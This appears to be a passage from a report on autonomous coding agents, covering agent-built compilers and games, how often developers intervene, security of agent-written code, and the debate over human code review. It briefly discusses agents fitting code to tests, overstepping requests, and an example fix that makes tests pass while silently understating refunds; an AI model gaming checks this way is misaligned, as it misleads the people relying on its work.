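Later systems have eased some of these limits, especially cost. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) describes another C compiler that agents wrote in Rust. It has 219,676 lines and took 123 hours and $44 in model charges to build with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. Carlini's project cost about 450 times as much, but the two are not directly comparable because the newer compiler's outside tests included smaller programs such as SQLite, not Linux.

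Agents in this system work on one folder at a time. A supervising agent merges a change only after checking it against the tests, and later agents inherit the tests and written notes along with the code. At one point the compiler passed 61 of 100 Csmith test programs. Repairs raised this to 93, and a later version still passed all 93. The other seven also timed out with an established compiler.

That is better than the frequent regressions Carlini reported, but the later checks reused the same 100 programs. New programs might reveal more faults, as they did in Carlini's compiler. When the same system worked on WebGL, a standard for 3D graphics in browsers, its agents fixed faults but also broke working features before they passed 2,017 of 2,019 test pages.

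This project also had substantial human input. Huang and colleagues chose the language features, processors and outside tests, set milestones and started each of the compiler's two phases. They supplied no compiler code or folder layout.

In *Harness-of-Harness*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents more of the planning. In each round, one agent chooses a small addition, a second writes it, and a third tests it. Starting from general requirements, the system worked for several days and more than 70 rounds on a first-person shooter with a story, working combat and sound. On FrontierSWE, a benchmark of large programming tasks, GPT-5.5's score rose from 22% to 73% over ten rounds.

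Some of that gain may come from extra computation, since each round uses the model in three roles. Still, the gain suggests that agents can take over some of the planning and testing that Lin and Carlini had to arrange by hand. The evidence for the game is weaker, because it comes from the people who built the system and because a test report can't show whether a game is fun.

Lattner's worry about code fitted to its tests came up again in July, in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026). Rinard examined a compiler that an agent had written under a developer's supervision and checked on only a small set of programs, and found no evidence that the agent had gamed those checks.

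None of these projects repeats Carlini's or Lin's task with only the model changed, so the improvements could come from better harnesses as much as from better models.

### When developers step in

The share of code an agent writes is a poor measure of how independently it works. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes its figure for code contributions from an Anthropic securities filing. According to the filing, engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. The percentage would be the same whether an engineer dictated every function or left an agent alone for a week. Agents also wrote essentially all of FastRender and all of OpenAI's million-line product, but on the OpenAI product, Lopopolo and his colleagues kept giving Codex new tasks for five months.

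The authorship share also leaves out discarded work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits. People may have rejected the rest, or the agents may have rewritten it.

Developers mostly step in when an agent misunderstands the request or goes beyond it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 57% watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. It also found that 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. Experience doesn't seem to make people less watchful. yage.ai (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which experienced users interrupted the agent more often than less experienced users (9% versus 5%).

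*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports that agents asked for help 125 times while translating six interpreters. Another agent, standing in for the user, handled 96 of these requests and passed 29 to a person. At about five minutes each, those 29 took less than two and a half hours of human attention. In ten of them the person clarified what the task required, and in six the person corrected an agent that had gone off track. No person wrote or edited code. So little help was probably enough because the original programs already defined the right behaviour.

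Agents seem to need much more steering on new ideas. Repocharts' *A Mechanical Engineer Quit Big Tech to Build With AI Agents* (2026) summarises one engineer's account of building DrawSolve, a tool that solves physics problems from sketches. The build took five months and more than 1,000 agent sessions. The engineer had to correct the agents constantly on the new core logic, where they tended to add complexity instead of finding the cause of a bug.

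There is some evidence that less involvement goes with less secure code. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied real sessions and counted the vulnerabilities that commits introduced:

| Who wrote the code | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- |
| People only | 0.12 |
| People and agents together | 0.15 |
| Agents only ("vibe coding") | 0.47 |

At these rates, 100,000 lines would contain 12, 15 or 47 vulnerabilities. But the developers weren't assigned to these groups, and those who leave all the code to an agent may know less about security or care less about a throwaway project. Users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, whichever way they worked, so how often they objected can't explain the difference.

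Corrections also tend to get lost between sessions, so the 12 experienced users in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) had to make similar corrections repeatedly. Lin's list of forbidden libraries and Carlini's new tests avoided this problem because every later agent received them.

### Does anyone need to read the code?

Some builders think people should now design checks rather than read code. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can serve every stated purpose of review more cheaply, and that people can't keep up with reviewing everything agents write, nor does requiring them to do so give real assurance. In June 2026, six engineers rebuilt the core of a warehouse platform in four days, with automated AI checks replacing most human review. The talk description, Software Architecture Gathering's *Six Engineers, Three Days, a Working Platform* (2026), reports that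 the system worked with a simulator but had architectural debt and left open questions about production use.

The C compiler is the best evidence for this position. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 200 hours to read it once, and might still miss that `-8u` gives the wrong number. Regehr's tools found such faults by running programs. They can be run again after every change, while a reader's knowledge of the code goes out of date as soon as agents rewrite it.

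In *The Coming Loop*, Armin Ronacher (2026), who created the Python web framework Flask, disagrees about code that has to last. He reports little success with unattended loops for code he cares about. He wants to be able to explain what his software does without asking a model first. He also finds that agents respond to each failure by adding a local defence instead of making the failure impossible, and that a loop repeats this many times.

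Suppose a bug in the web shop leaves some orders marked "refunded" with no amount, and the accountant's report crashes on them. An agent might write:

```
refund = order.refund_amount or 0
```

The crash disappears and the tests pass, but the report now understates the refunds. Other pages may soon get the same line of code. It would be better for the order service to reject any refunded order without an amount, so that no page has to handle a missing amount.

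An automated check could easily enforce this rule once somebody has written it down, but somebody first has to realise that the shop needs it, and the failing report points only to the crash. Ronacher says his complaint is based on personal experience and taste, and he gives no measurements. Still, it fits Patel and colleagues' finding that altered input checks and error handling predicted later failures, while complexity did not.

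The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ronacher has used loops successfully to port a program to another language, and recommends them for performance experiments and security scans. A port can be checked against the old program, and experimental code doesn't have to last. Carlini says he is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

The compiler and the browser can't settle the disagreement over lasting code, because both were research projects that nobody had to keep running for customers. A test on software with customers would also have to measure a risk that Ronacher raises. If a team can maintain its program only with the strongest models, a price rise or a trade restriction could leave it with code that nobody there understands.
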